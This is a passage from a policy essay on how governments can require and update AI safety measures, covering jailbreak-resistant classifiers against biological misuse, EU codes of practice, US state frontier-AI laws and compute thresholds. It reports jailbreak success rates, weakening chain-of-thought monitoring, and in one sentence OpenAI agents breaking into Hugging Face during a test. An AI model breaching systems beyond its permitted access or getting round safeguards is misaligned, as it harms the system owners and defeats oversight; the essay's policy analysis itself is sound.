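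### Reasonable practicability

British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Some risks are so high that no precaution makes them tolerable, and others are so low that no further precautions are needed.

The AI Act has a similar structure, though it does not use this phrase. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and imposes almost no duties on ordinary uses such as spam filters. "High-risk" systems, such as those that help run power grids or select job applicants, fall in between. Their providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Under an ALARP reading, a provider could also stop when a further safeguard would be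 grossly disproportionate. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, but the Code also requires measures in proportion to systemic risk.

ALARP is useful because an advanced method is not always worth requiring. It is hard to apply to frontier AI, though, because it needs an estimate of how much harm a safeguard prevents. A factory can count injuries before and after it installs a guard on a machine, but nobody has comparable figures for biological attacks carried out with an AI model's help. Developers do know what a safeguard costs, so a straightforward comparison will tend to favour doing less. The requirement of gross disproportion partly corrects for this by tipping the balance towards safety. The Future Society goes further and argues that the precautionary principle justifies more demanding measures, even at greater cost, where risks are uncertain or elevated.

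### Evidence to ask for before a mandate

A regulator also needs evidence that a particular mitigation meets these yardsticks. The most important evidence is that the mitigation holds up against people trying hard to defeat it. The Code requires signatories to test their safeguards in this way, for instance by attempting jailbreaks or by retraining the model to remove its defences. They must also consider whether anyone has got around the safeguard and how likely its effectiveness is to change. For example, the effectiveness of monitoring an agent's chain of thought is likely to decline, since AISI has found that the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

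A safeguard can be worth requiring even if attackers can beat it. AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a regulator that waited for a perfect one would never require any. It makes more sense to ask how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to get past a safeguard, and what that safeguard adds to others already in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review commissioned by the UK government and led by Yoshua Bengio, recommends layering several approaches, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

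Someone other than the developer should be able to reproduce the result. The Code's glossary lists several ways to show this, including peer review, reproduction by a third party, and secure release of the test data and software to the AI Office. Secure release is particularly useful for safeguards against misuse, because a full public description of a filter can help people get around it.

More than one company should also be able to carry out the mitigation. A mitigation may depend on one developer's model design, or on data that nobody else has. If a regulator requires it, competitors can't comply, and the company that invented it gains a legal advantage. This is much less of a worry once two unrelated companies have made the mitigation work.

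Finally, the regulator needs to know what resources the mitigation uses and what side effects it has. A filter uses computing power, slows down answers and sometimes blocks a harmless request. The Code encourages precise methods for this reason, and gives the example of reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness for biomedical research.

Good test results can mislead. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They criticise AI researchers who would call a model safe because its developer finds nothing wrong with it at release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and its test flights are only part of the evidence. A regulator should therefore ask the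 developer whether a mitigation passed its tests, why it works, and what would make it stop working.

### A candidate: filters against biological weapons

Several developers use classifiers to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. These classifiers are AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. There is enough evidence about these classifiers to try the tests on them.

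In early 2025, Anthropic published test results for its "constitutional classifiers". When it ran 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts against a model, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Human testers found no universal jailbreak for an earlier version in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened a more usable version to a public challenge, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was about chemical weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about biological ones. These results show why a regulator should check that a developer's figures for resistance to jailbreaks and for refusals of harmless requests come from the same version.

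Independent tests support the same conclusion. AISI measured a roughly fortyfold rise in the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. In FAR.AI's tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held up under conditions that broke two others. Both sets of tests measured all of a company's defences together, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from classifiers. But they do show that outsiders can confirm strong protection and that more than one company can provide it.

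The drawbacks of these filters have shrunk quickly. Anthropic reported that its 2025 classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it described a new design that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline in the same study. These are the company's own figures, and an average over all users can hide a high refusal rate for a few. Most people never ask about viruses, so the mistaken refusals probably fall largely on biologists and doctors. Before requiring such a filter, a regulator should want an independent measurement of the refusal rate for those users.

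There is a good case for requiring classifiers on models that people use through a company's own servers, but not on open-weight models, whose users can leave the classifier out. A regulator would be unwise to prescribe Anthropic's 2025 design, which the company improved on within a year. Whether to write the requirement as a broad principle or a detailed rule is a separate decision.

### A practice the EU chose not to require

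The EU has already refused to mandate one practice because it was not ready. On 10 June 2026 it published a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents the code as practical help with the AI Act's transparency duties. Providers who sign it generally have to attach digitally signed data to their systems' output and add a watermark that people can't perceive but software can detect.

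People can remove these marks, for example to pass off a fake video as real. Forensic detection instead tries to recognise AI-generated content from traces in the content itself. The first draft, in December 2025, made forensic detection mandatory, according to the National Law Review. The final version made it optional because it was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. By then, the drafters had consulted on two drafts, and the AI Office had commissioned expert studies of the available techniques, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

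The decision has a drawback, since forensic detection would be most useful for the fakes that the other methods miss. But a mandatory detector that often made mistakes could also do harm, by labelling real footage as fake or failing to flag a fake. The drafters also had specific criteria for judging the technique, because the Act requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The EU's rules for frontier models have few comparable criteria for individual safeguards.

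The code sets a deadline for another immature practice instead of making it optional. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools able to read one another's watermarks, and they can choose among four approaches. Slaughter and May note that most of the technical solutions for this do not exist yet. The deadline is reasonable if the main obstacle is that companies have not agreed on a common method, because it gives them a reason to agree, but a deadline helps much less when nobody knows how to make a technique reliable.

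Under the code, signatories "will" take some measures, are "encouraged" to take others and "may" take the rest. This wording lets a regulator name a promising practice before requiring it, so companies know what they may eventually have to do. The approach works only if someone later checks whether the optional practices have matured.

### When to act

Companies and legislators have argued since at least 2024 about how long to wait before requiring a practice. SB 1047, a California bill from that year, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. An early version would also have let the state sue them before any harm had occurred. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill only with amendments. It argued that the state should hold companies liable if they caused a catastrophe,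 but should not decide which precautions they took, because they were still working out best practice. It also wanted the quality of a company's safety plan to count in deciding whether the company had been careful enough.

Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic had requested to California's SB 1047. In August 2024 Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. That October Anthropic urged governments to regulate within eighteen months, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53. By then it supported binding disclosure rules, but it still objected to rigid government standards because evaluation methods become outdated within months.

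Anthropic had an obvious interest in how tightly the state regulated it, but the objection is serious. If California had written a test into law in 2024, that test could have become as uninformative as The Last Ones. Feakins and colleagues raise a related concern that one proposal would turn the arguments in safety cases into hard standards, removing the flexibility that makes them useful.

However, liability after the event is a poor substitute for precautions. A company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of a lawsuit has the least effect on managers who don't expect a catastrophe to happen. Delaying a requirement also mainly benefits developers that wouldn't adopt good safeguards voluntarily, since careful developers may adopt them without a law. The xAI and Google models that failed FAR.AI's tests had weak safeguards even though competitors had already shown that much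 stronger protection was possible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma alone is therefore not an argument for either acting early or waiting. Which mistake is worse depends on why companies are not already doing better.

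Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in frontier AI risk management by whether scientists lack agreement, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to carry out what experts already agree on. This sorting helps show which practices are ready to be required. A mandate can help most with the third kind of problem, because companies already know what to do but aren't putting in enough effort. AISI found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts in. This suggests that weak protection against biological misuse is largely a problem of the third kind, at least for models on a company's own servers, so there is little reason to delay requiring stronger safeguards for those models.

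When scientists disagree about which method works, requiring one would make a guess legally binding. They disagree about how to monitor AI agents, so a regulator would do better to require companies to report how well their monitors work than to prescribe a particular monitor. A practice with few known problems isn't necessarily ready to be required either. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the areas where they found few open problems may be the ones researchers understand least.

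## Writing requirements that can absorb better methods

The wording of a requirement largely determines what happens when a better method appears. For example, a legislature could write a duty to test a model's safeguards against biological misuse in several ways. It could name the test that developers must run, or set a result that their safeguards must achieve. It could require each developer to write, publish and follow its own testing plan. It could require "state-of-the-art" testing without defining the term. Or it could refer to a document that another body maintains, such as a technical standard, either in a fixed edition or in whichever edition is current.

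| Form of the duty | Who updates it | Company's certainty that it complies | Cost of enforcement | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named technique | Legislature or regulator | High | Low | Companies keep running a test that has stopped being informative |
| Measurable outcome | Companies change their methods; the regulator changes the target and the measurement | High, once the measurement is fixed | Moderate, since someone has to repeat the measurement | Companies aim at the measurement, not at safety |
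| Company's own framework | The company | High, since it wrote the text | Low for checking that the company follows it, high for judging whether it is any good | The company lowers its own standard |
| Open term | Nobody formally; the meaning shifts with the field | Low | High, since each case needs expert judgement | The regulator never says what the term means |
| Outside document, fixed edition | Legislature or regulator, by adopting a new edition | High | Low | The law keeps an edition that its publisher has replaced |
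| Outside document, current edition | The body that maintains it | High until the next edition | Low | The body is slow, or the industry dominates it |

### One duty in five forms

Suppose that when the law passes, developers usually test these safeguards by running thousands of automatically generated jailbreak attempts and counting how many succeed. A year later, researchers show that a small team of experts, given two weeks, can find universal jailbreaks that the automated attempts miss.

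If the law names the automated test, every developer keeps running it and passing. A careful developer can add the expert test, but it still has to pay for the automated one, and its competitors don't have to follow. The advantage of naming the test is that everyone knows what the law requires, and an official can check compliance by asking for the test records. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of rule to a speed limit, which sets out in advance what drivers may do and which the police can enforce almost mechanically.

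A legislature can make such a rule less rigid by accepting equivalent measures. The European Commission's Code of Practice does this for cybersecurity. It lists specific security measures, and a signatory that departs from one must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective. A similar clause for safeguard testing would let a developer replace the automated attempts with the expert test as soon as it appeared. But the clause would not require the change, so developers that were content with the old test could keep using it.

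A rule could set a measurable outcome, such as that no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. Developers could then choose their own safeguards and adopt better ones without needing approval. Schuett and colleagues suggest a similar approach to misuse, in which standards bodies set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and developers choose the safeguards. But a figure of 1% means little unless the law also specifies which attempts count. If only automated attempts count, a model could score 0.5% even though experts could still jailbreak it within a day. If developers choose the attempts, they have a reason to choose easy ones.

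Companies may also design their products to pass the measurement. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

If the law makes each developer follow its own plan, the response to the better test depends on the developer. One company may rewrite its plan within a week to include the expert team, which the law would then require it to use, while another may leave its plan alone, in which case the law still requires the automated test. Checking whether a company has followed its plan is easy if the plan requires two outside teams to each attack the safeguards for two weeks, but nearly impossible if it requires only "appropriate testing".

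The Code states this duty in open terms, requiring "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". These terms can come to cover the expert test without an amendment, but nobody can say exactly when. A developer that runs only the automated test a month after researchers publish the expert test might or might not be in breach. The Code helps a little by calling for an interpretation that serves its purpose, given how fast AI develops. The AI Office could therefore argue that an outdated test no longer counts, but it would have to prove this with expert evidence, one company at a time. If it never tries, companies will probably adopt the least demanding reading they can defend.

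Finally, the law might refer to a published standard for testing safeguards. If it cites the 2026 edition and the standards body adds the expert test in 2028, the law still requires the 2026 version, just as many American limits on workplace chemicals went unchanged for decades. If it instead cites whichever edition is current, the duty changes as soon as a new one is published, and every company can read exactly what it must do. Citing the current edition combines certainty with automatic updating better than any of the other forms.

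Relying on standards bodies gives part of the lawmaking to unelected people. Schuett and colleagues warn that industry may dominate a standards body, and that working by consensus can make it slow. They suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether following a particular standard counts as compliance. A regulator could then stop accepting an edition that had become too weak, even if the standards body refused to change it.

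A legislature can also combine these forms. The law could require state-of-the-art testing and let the regulator publish a list of tests it currently accepts. Companies that used a listed test would know they complied, and the regulator could change the list without going back to the legislature. The legislature would then have to decide how much detail to put in the law and how much in the list, and who should write that detail.

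### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues offer a method for making these decisions. They place requirements on a spectrum from broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules about what a company must do. The right point on the spectrum can differ between requirements and change over time. Details can go into legislation, agency regulations, or voluntary standards, and each level is usually more specific than the one above it.

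Their method starts by setting an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. A specific rule makes sense if experts understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. The need for legal certainty also favours specific rules. If companies' interests differ sharply from the public's, the regulator should either write specific rules or watch closely how companies apply broad ones.

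The next step in the method is to decide who should fill in the details. The best candidate has the expertise and the information, can update the text as often as necessary, and has interests close to the public's. A legislature or regulator should also be able to oversee whoever it gives the job to.

Schuett and colleagues apply this method to nine practices from the UK government's 2023 paper on emerging safety processes. They conclude that the duty to test models for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract at every level, even in voluntary standards. A good test depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better instructions, extra tools or further training. The best way to do this differs between models, and a company's own staff know their model best. AISI raised a model's score by using better software, which confirms that elicitation matters.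 But AISI is an outside body, so its result also shows that a company's staff are not the only people who can do elicitation well.

Schuett and colleagues argue that the duty to report information to the government can already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for, many companies already publish model cards, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. The EU's detailed requirements for Model Reports have since shown that such a duty is possible.

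Security falls in between. Nobody is sure which attacks on AI systems are feasible or which defences work, but national security agencies have long experience of protecting secrets from other governments. Regulators and standards bodies can draw on that experience to write fairly detailed requirements, even though AI companies know their own systems better.

Schuett and colleagues conclude from all nine practices that governments should begin by requiring frontier developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. They recommend that governments watch closely how developers do this, with access to the necessary information, the power to correct bad practice, and independent evaluators to check companies' claims. Some officials might work permanently in the companies' offices. Schuett and colleagues also recommend that governments urgently build up their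 own expertise and gradually make requirements more specific as best practices emerge and regulators learn more.

Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation for two research centres in 2023, had proposed a similar sequence for model testing. Developers would first report which assessments they ran, and regulators would turn these into specific requirements over time. They thought it was too early to write a set of tests into law because there was no agreed set. They also warned against letting developers judge their own test results, and wanted the government to develop its own testing expertise.

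Regulation can also move from detailed rules towards principles. Schuett and colleagues describe how American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules for power plants. The rules failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many people considered them too burdensome, so the regulators moved towards principles from the 1990s. But they had started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators have less expertise than the industry, which is a good reason for them to start with principles.

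### Testing the assumptions

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that more detailed rules might be better if any assumption is wrong. They wrote in 2024, and events in the next two years are relevant to all seven.

The case for flexible requirements rests on the assumption that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly. That assumption still looks right. AISI's estimates of cyber progress became outdated within months, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A detailed rule from 2024 would probably have handled both badly.

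Schuett and colleagues assumed that many safety practices are still at an early stage, which now holds for some practices but not others. Experts still disagree about how to monitor AI agents, but outside testers have confirmed that strong defences against biological misuse exist. For models that run on a company's own servers, a government could therefore be more specific about biological safeguards than Schuett and colleagues recommended, by setting a minimum level of resistance to expert attack and reviewing it regularly.

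They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, because developers employ many of the leading researchers and have full access to their own models. This is largely true of safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, but less true of tests. AISI built the Zero Energy cyber range, and FAR.AI compared competitors' safeguards, which no single developer could easily do. A government that wants better tests can therefore pay outsiders to develop them, as well as encourage companies to do so.

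The evidence strongly supports the assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Google and xAI, for example, left models with weak safeguards after competitors had shown that better ones were possible. But Schuett and colleagues admit that this assumption does not settle the choice between rules and principles. A company that cares too little about safety may interpret a principle in its own favour or follow a rule to the letter while ignoring its purpose, so someone has to monitor it under either approach.

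They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information. In the EU, Model Reports and formal requests have given the Commission more information, although it still learned of some incidents from the press. AISI has much of the expertise a regulator would need, but it cannot regulate.

The advice depends most on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. There is very little evidence for this yet, because by late November 2026 the AI Office had not published any judgement of companies' safety answers. The assumption still sounds plausible, since a teacher can often recognise a good answer without being able to write one. However, FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard suggests that writing rules may be easier than Schuett and colleagues expected, at least where good practice exists. If regulators turn out to be poor judges,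 broad principles would leave companies largely free to do as they liked.

Their last assumption is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and very large. This is probably still true of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California and New York use a revenue threshold to exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties. The EU, however, decides which companies to cover mainly by how much computation they used to train a model. As more companies cross the EU's threshold, some may lack both the lawyers and the safety staff to work out what "state of the art" means.

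### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework legally binding, and New York has adopted the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that legislators copied the framework requirements from California. In January, before Hochul signed the amendments, Kodama and Chen had described New York's frameworks as more detailed than California's.

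Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which also finds the framework requirements identical, lists what a framework must cover. A developer must describe how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations, and how it uses third parties to check whether they work. It must also explain how it protects model weights, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

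The framework has to address these subjects, but the laws say little about how well it must do so. For instance, a developer has to explain how it tests its biological safeguards, but it can choose the test. It also has to say how it incorporates standards and best practices. This gives outsiders something to compare the framework with, though a fairly general description would probably satisfy the requirement.

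The original RAISE Act went further. It required an annual independent audit and prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable risk" is an open term, and companies could not rewrite it. According to Cooley, the amendment removed both provisions and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one $3 million.

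New York kept one way to update the requirements. The amended act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules, including the power to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California gave no similar power to the agency that administers its law. The New York office could perhaps make every large developer publish which jailbreak tests it ran and how long the safeguards held. It is less clear whether the office could require a particular test, because the rest of the act is mainly about disclosure.

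The main weakness of both laws is that a company can lower its own standard and still comply. Suppose a company promises in its framework that two outside teams will attack its biological safeguards for two weeks before each release. If the testing threatens to delay a launch, the company can replace it with a round of internal testing, publish the new version of the framework with a short justification, and follow that version instead. The state could fine the company for breaking the old promise, but apparently not for withdrawing it. SaferAI's reviewers found that companies do make changes like this.

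The laws also give companies a reason to promise little, because those that commit to the most face the most risk of being fined. A developer that commits to two outside teams risks a fine if it uses only one, while a developer that says it "may consider" outside testing can hardly break its word.

Publication somewhat discourages companies from weakening their frameworks. Journalists, customers and competitors can compare versions, and a company that does so has to give a reason in public. That may embarrass a company that sells itself as careful, but it will have much less effect on one whose customers don't care about that.

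Schuett and colleagues also wanted companies to work out the details themselves, but under close oversight from people who could correct them. California and New York give companies that freedom with much less oversight.

The EU's Code also starts from a framework that the company writes, but it adds an outside standard. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must update its framework to keep it "at least state-of-the-art". A company that revised its framework to replace two outside teams with internal testing would therefore have to follow the new version and also argue that internal testing was among the most advanced methods available.

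Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to assess whether their framework still works at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it has become inadequate or that they aren't following it. Examples of such grounds in the European Commission's text include serious incidents, near misses, and safeguards that have become much less effective or are likely to. If researchers published a test that got past a signatory's biological filter in a day, the signatory would probably have to start an assessment straight away.

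In the assessment, the company asks whether its methods suit the risks of its models, now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It also looks for cases where it failed to follow the framework, explains why they happened, and makes a plan if they could happen again. Every update comes with a changelog, so the AI Office can see any weakening of the framework as soon as it receives the new version.

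The Code also limits what a company can write in its framework. For the main systemic risks, the framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached. The company must justify these levels and leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests have underestimated the model or someone gets around a safeguard. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached, so it has to think about the next safeguards before it needs them.

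A company could still set its levels too high or assess itself too leniently. The Code can prevent this only if the AI Office knows the state of the art well enough to tell a company that its framework has fallen behind. California's system doesn't depend on expert staff in this way, because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a framework has fallen behind.

### The threshold that aged

A single number can also make a rule outdated, even if nobody disputes how to measure it. For example, the AI Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, so the definition changes as the field advances, but the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations stays the same.

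Lawmakers had good reasons to want a number. Before training starts, a company can estimate how much computation it will use, but it may not know what the model can do until much later. Schuett and colleagues describe computation as a rough guide to capability, which is only a rough guide to risk. They think it works best as a first filter, followed by a closer assessment to determine which duties apply.

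The chairs of the Code's safety chapter drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's final text in July 2025, they said the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed, because only a handful of models exceeded it, but they cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. Some companies release several models, so there would be fewer providers than models, but there could easily be more than 15.

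In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote that tens of models were likely to cross the regulatory threshold in the coming months. He described the threshold as dating from 2023 and based on what the technology could do then.

Even the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California and New York use, ten times the EU's, may not stay selective for long. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado traces the figure to a 2023 American executive order. No model on the market had crossed it then, and Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold would cover all of these that reach its market, as well as models that used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

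The threshold can also miss dangerous models. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. Distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's ability. Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models use much of their computation when they answer questions, which a count of training operations leaves out. A company might arrange its training to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to American bank customers who split up large payments because banks must report any transaction above $10,000.

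The AI Office's more immediate problem is that the threshold catches too many models. Its staff would have to read more Model Reports and supervise more companies, including some whose models are well behind the frontier, which would leave less time for the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold could also lower what counts as best practice under the Code, because less advanced companies would join the group whose views define it.

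The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which avoids a full legislative procedure but still takes time. Maldonado notes that the AI Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. A company can also argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should not count as posing systemic risk. The chairs asked the Commission to make that process quick and reliable. They also suggested thresholds that take account of capabilities, and a public statement that the AI Office would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

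Each of these options has a drawback. Individual exemptions are precise, but the AI Office has to examine every claim. A statement of enforcement priorities is quick to issue, but companies may not want to rely on it because the law would not change. A capability threshold would fit the Act's definition better than a count of operations, but it would need tests, and those can become outdated within a year. Raising the threshold number of operations would be the simplest remedy, but the new number would eventually become outdated too.

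According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Maldonado, writing after Illinois had joined California and New York in regulating frontier models, still gives the EU's figure as 10²⁵. It is unclear whether the Commission formally moved to change it in the last months of 2026. Bertuzzi sees a conflict between adaptable rules and predictable ones, since companies that plan a model years ahead want to know which duties will apply to it. But leaving the threshold alone does not make the rules fully predictable, because a company just above it still has to guess whether the AI Office will treat its model as a systemic risk.

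## Revising a requirement and applying it to existing models

A regulator that finds a requirement out of date can explain it differently, rewrite it, or ask the legislature for a new law. These routes differ in how much they can change, who can block them and how long they take.

### Guidance

The AI Office can at any time explain what the Code of Practice means, without asking the European Parliament or the companies that signed the Code. The Code's opening principles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, call for signatories to interpret the chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". Companies therefore don't have to sign anything new when the Office publishes guidance.

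The European Commission can issue guidance quickly. It took comments in April and May 2025 on guidelines about which models and companies the rules cover, and published the guidelines that July. But its report on Commitment 8, the part of the Code about who inside a company is responsible for risk, did not come out until October 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code. The Commission concentrated on one measure because it saw the greatest need for clarification there. Guidance can also go out of date. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting elections from online manipulation in 2024, and The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still consulting on an update, partly to deal with generative AI.

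Nobody can formally veto guidance, but it can't add a duty that has no basis in the Code or the Act. For example, the Code already requires state-of-the-art testing, so the AI Office could issue guidance saying that automated jailbreak attempts alone no longer qualify. It could not use guidance to make every company pay for an annual audit. A company that disagrees with the AI Office's interpretation can follow its own, and only the EU's courts can settle the question.

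The AI Office also discusses the Code with companies in a Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories set up the taskforce to make sure they apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. Such a clause in a company's safety framework allows it to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Office also explained how studying people's use of a model after release can help a company assess systemic risk.

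The AI Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin (2026), a German technology magazine. Companies that did not attend could therefore read its views within three weeks. The meeting only clarified companies' existing duty under the Code to monitor their models after release, although Digital Magazin presents this as a new obligation. The AI Office had not yet settled how to judge whether a competitor's model is less safe, which a company would need to know before using a marginal-risk clause.

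### A new version of the Code

A formal revision can add measures or make existing ones stricter. The drafting of the first Code is the best guide to how long a revision would take. The European Commission (2024) planned for nine months when it invited people to take part. Work started on 30 September 2024, when nearly 1,000 participants were due to meet online, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Thirteen independent experts led the work. They considered more than 1,600 written submissions and published drafts in November, December and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the first meeting. That was more than two months after the original deadline, according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*.

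Approval took another three weeks. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code on 1 August. They had to decide whether it adequately covered the Act's obligations, and if either had decided it didn't, companies probably couldn't have relied on it.

Later codes may take less time. The AI Office began work on the code for marking AI-generated content on 5 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and published the final version seven months later, after two drafts instead of three. The chairs of the safety chapter thought a review of the existing Code need not be as thorough as the original drafting.

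In its opinion of 1 August 2025, the European Commission expected the AI Office to coordinate updates to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice at least every two years. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that new technology, emerging risks or experience of enforcement could prompt an update. The Commission also kept the power to issue guidance between updates, which would be the faster response to an urgent threat. In later questions and answers, last updated in July 2026, the Commission commits to slightly less, promising that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years but saying only that it "may" facilitate formal updates. A review could therefore end without any change to the text.

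The chairs asked the Commission to publish a mechanism for updating the Code together with the Code itself. It would have provided for regular reviews and, "in very rare and exceptional cases", emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The Commission has said only that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates. If a new kind of attack defeated every company's safeguards, the AI Office could issue guidance, but it has no published procedure for changing the Code within days.

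By December 2026 there was no public sign that a revision had begun. In September the European Commission's web page still offered the July 2025 text and announced no new one, and in late November its questions and answers did not mention a revision. The review is due by the summer of 2027. If a new text took as long as the first Code, the drafters would have had to start in the autumn of 2026 to have it approved by then.

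Even an approved revision would not automatically bind anyone. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), signatories will be invited to sign the updated Code, and any signatory may withdraw at any time. Each company can therefore refuse a revision, though it can't stop others from accepting it. But the Commission expects a company outside the Code to explain how it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and may send it more requests for information. If the comparison used the new version, the revision would put some pressure even on companies that rejected it. However, the leading developers know that the Commission wants their signatures, which gives them bargaining power while the experts are drafting.

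The Act offers a way to reduce that power. Under Article 56 (European Union, 2024), the Commission may approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". A committee of national representatives votes on such acts and can block them. So far the Commission has kept the Code voluntary, and nobody knows what general validity would mean for a company that refused to sign.

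### Changing the AI Act

The Commission can change some technical parts of the Act, including the compute threshold, through a delegated act. It can't use one to rewrite the main duties on systemic risk, such as the duty to evaluate models. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the text and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A delegated act therefore usually takes at least three months after adoption, plus preparation time. There is no record of how long a change to the threshold takes, because by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to making one.

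Those duties can change only through new legislation, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. The original Act became law just over three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and they became law about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026).

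This does not show that the EU can generally tighten its rules in eight months. The amendments were mainly meant to postpone duties for high-risk systems, in some cases by sixteen months, partly because the necessary standards were late. Companies had lobbied for a pause, and negotiators had to finish before the original duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reported that the Commission was considering a separate fast-track proposal in case the talks took too long. A proposal to strengthen safeguards would probably face opposition from the companies, and would have no such deadline.

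However, the package also tightened the law in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. This was a response to the spread of such systems since the Act passed. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers can therefore sometimes deal with a new danger quickly by adding a measure to a bill that has to pass anyway.

### Rulemaking in New York and California

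US legislatures often let an agency write detailed rules under a law. The agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. New York has given this power to its Department of Financial Services, which may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's administrative law requires at least 60 days for comments on a proposed rule, and another 45 if the agency substantially revises it.

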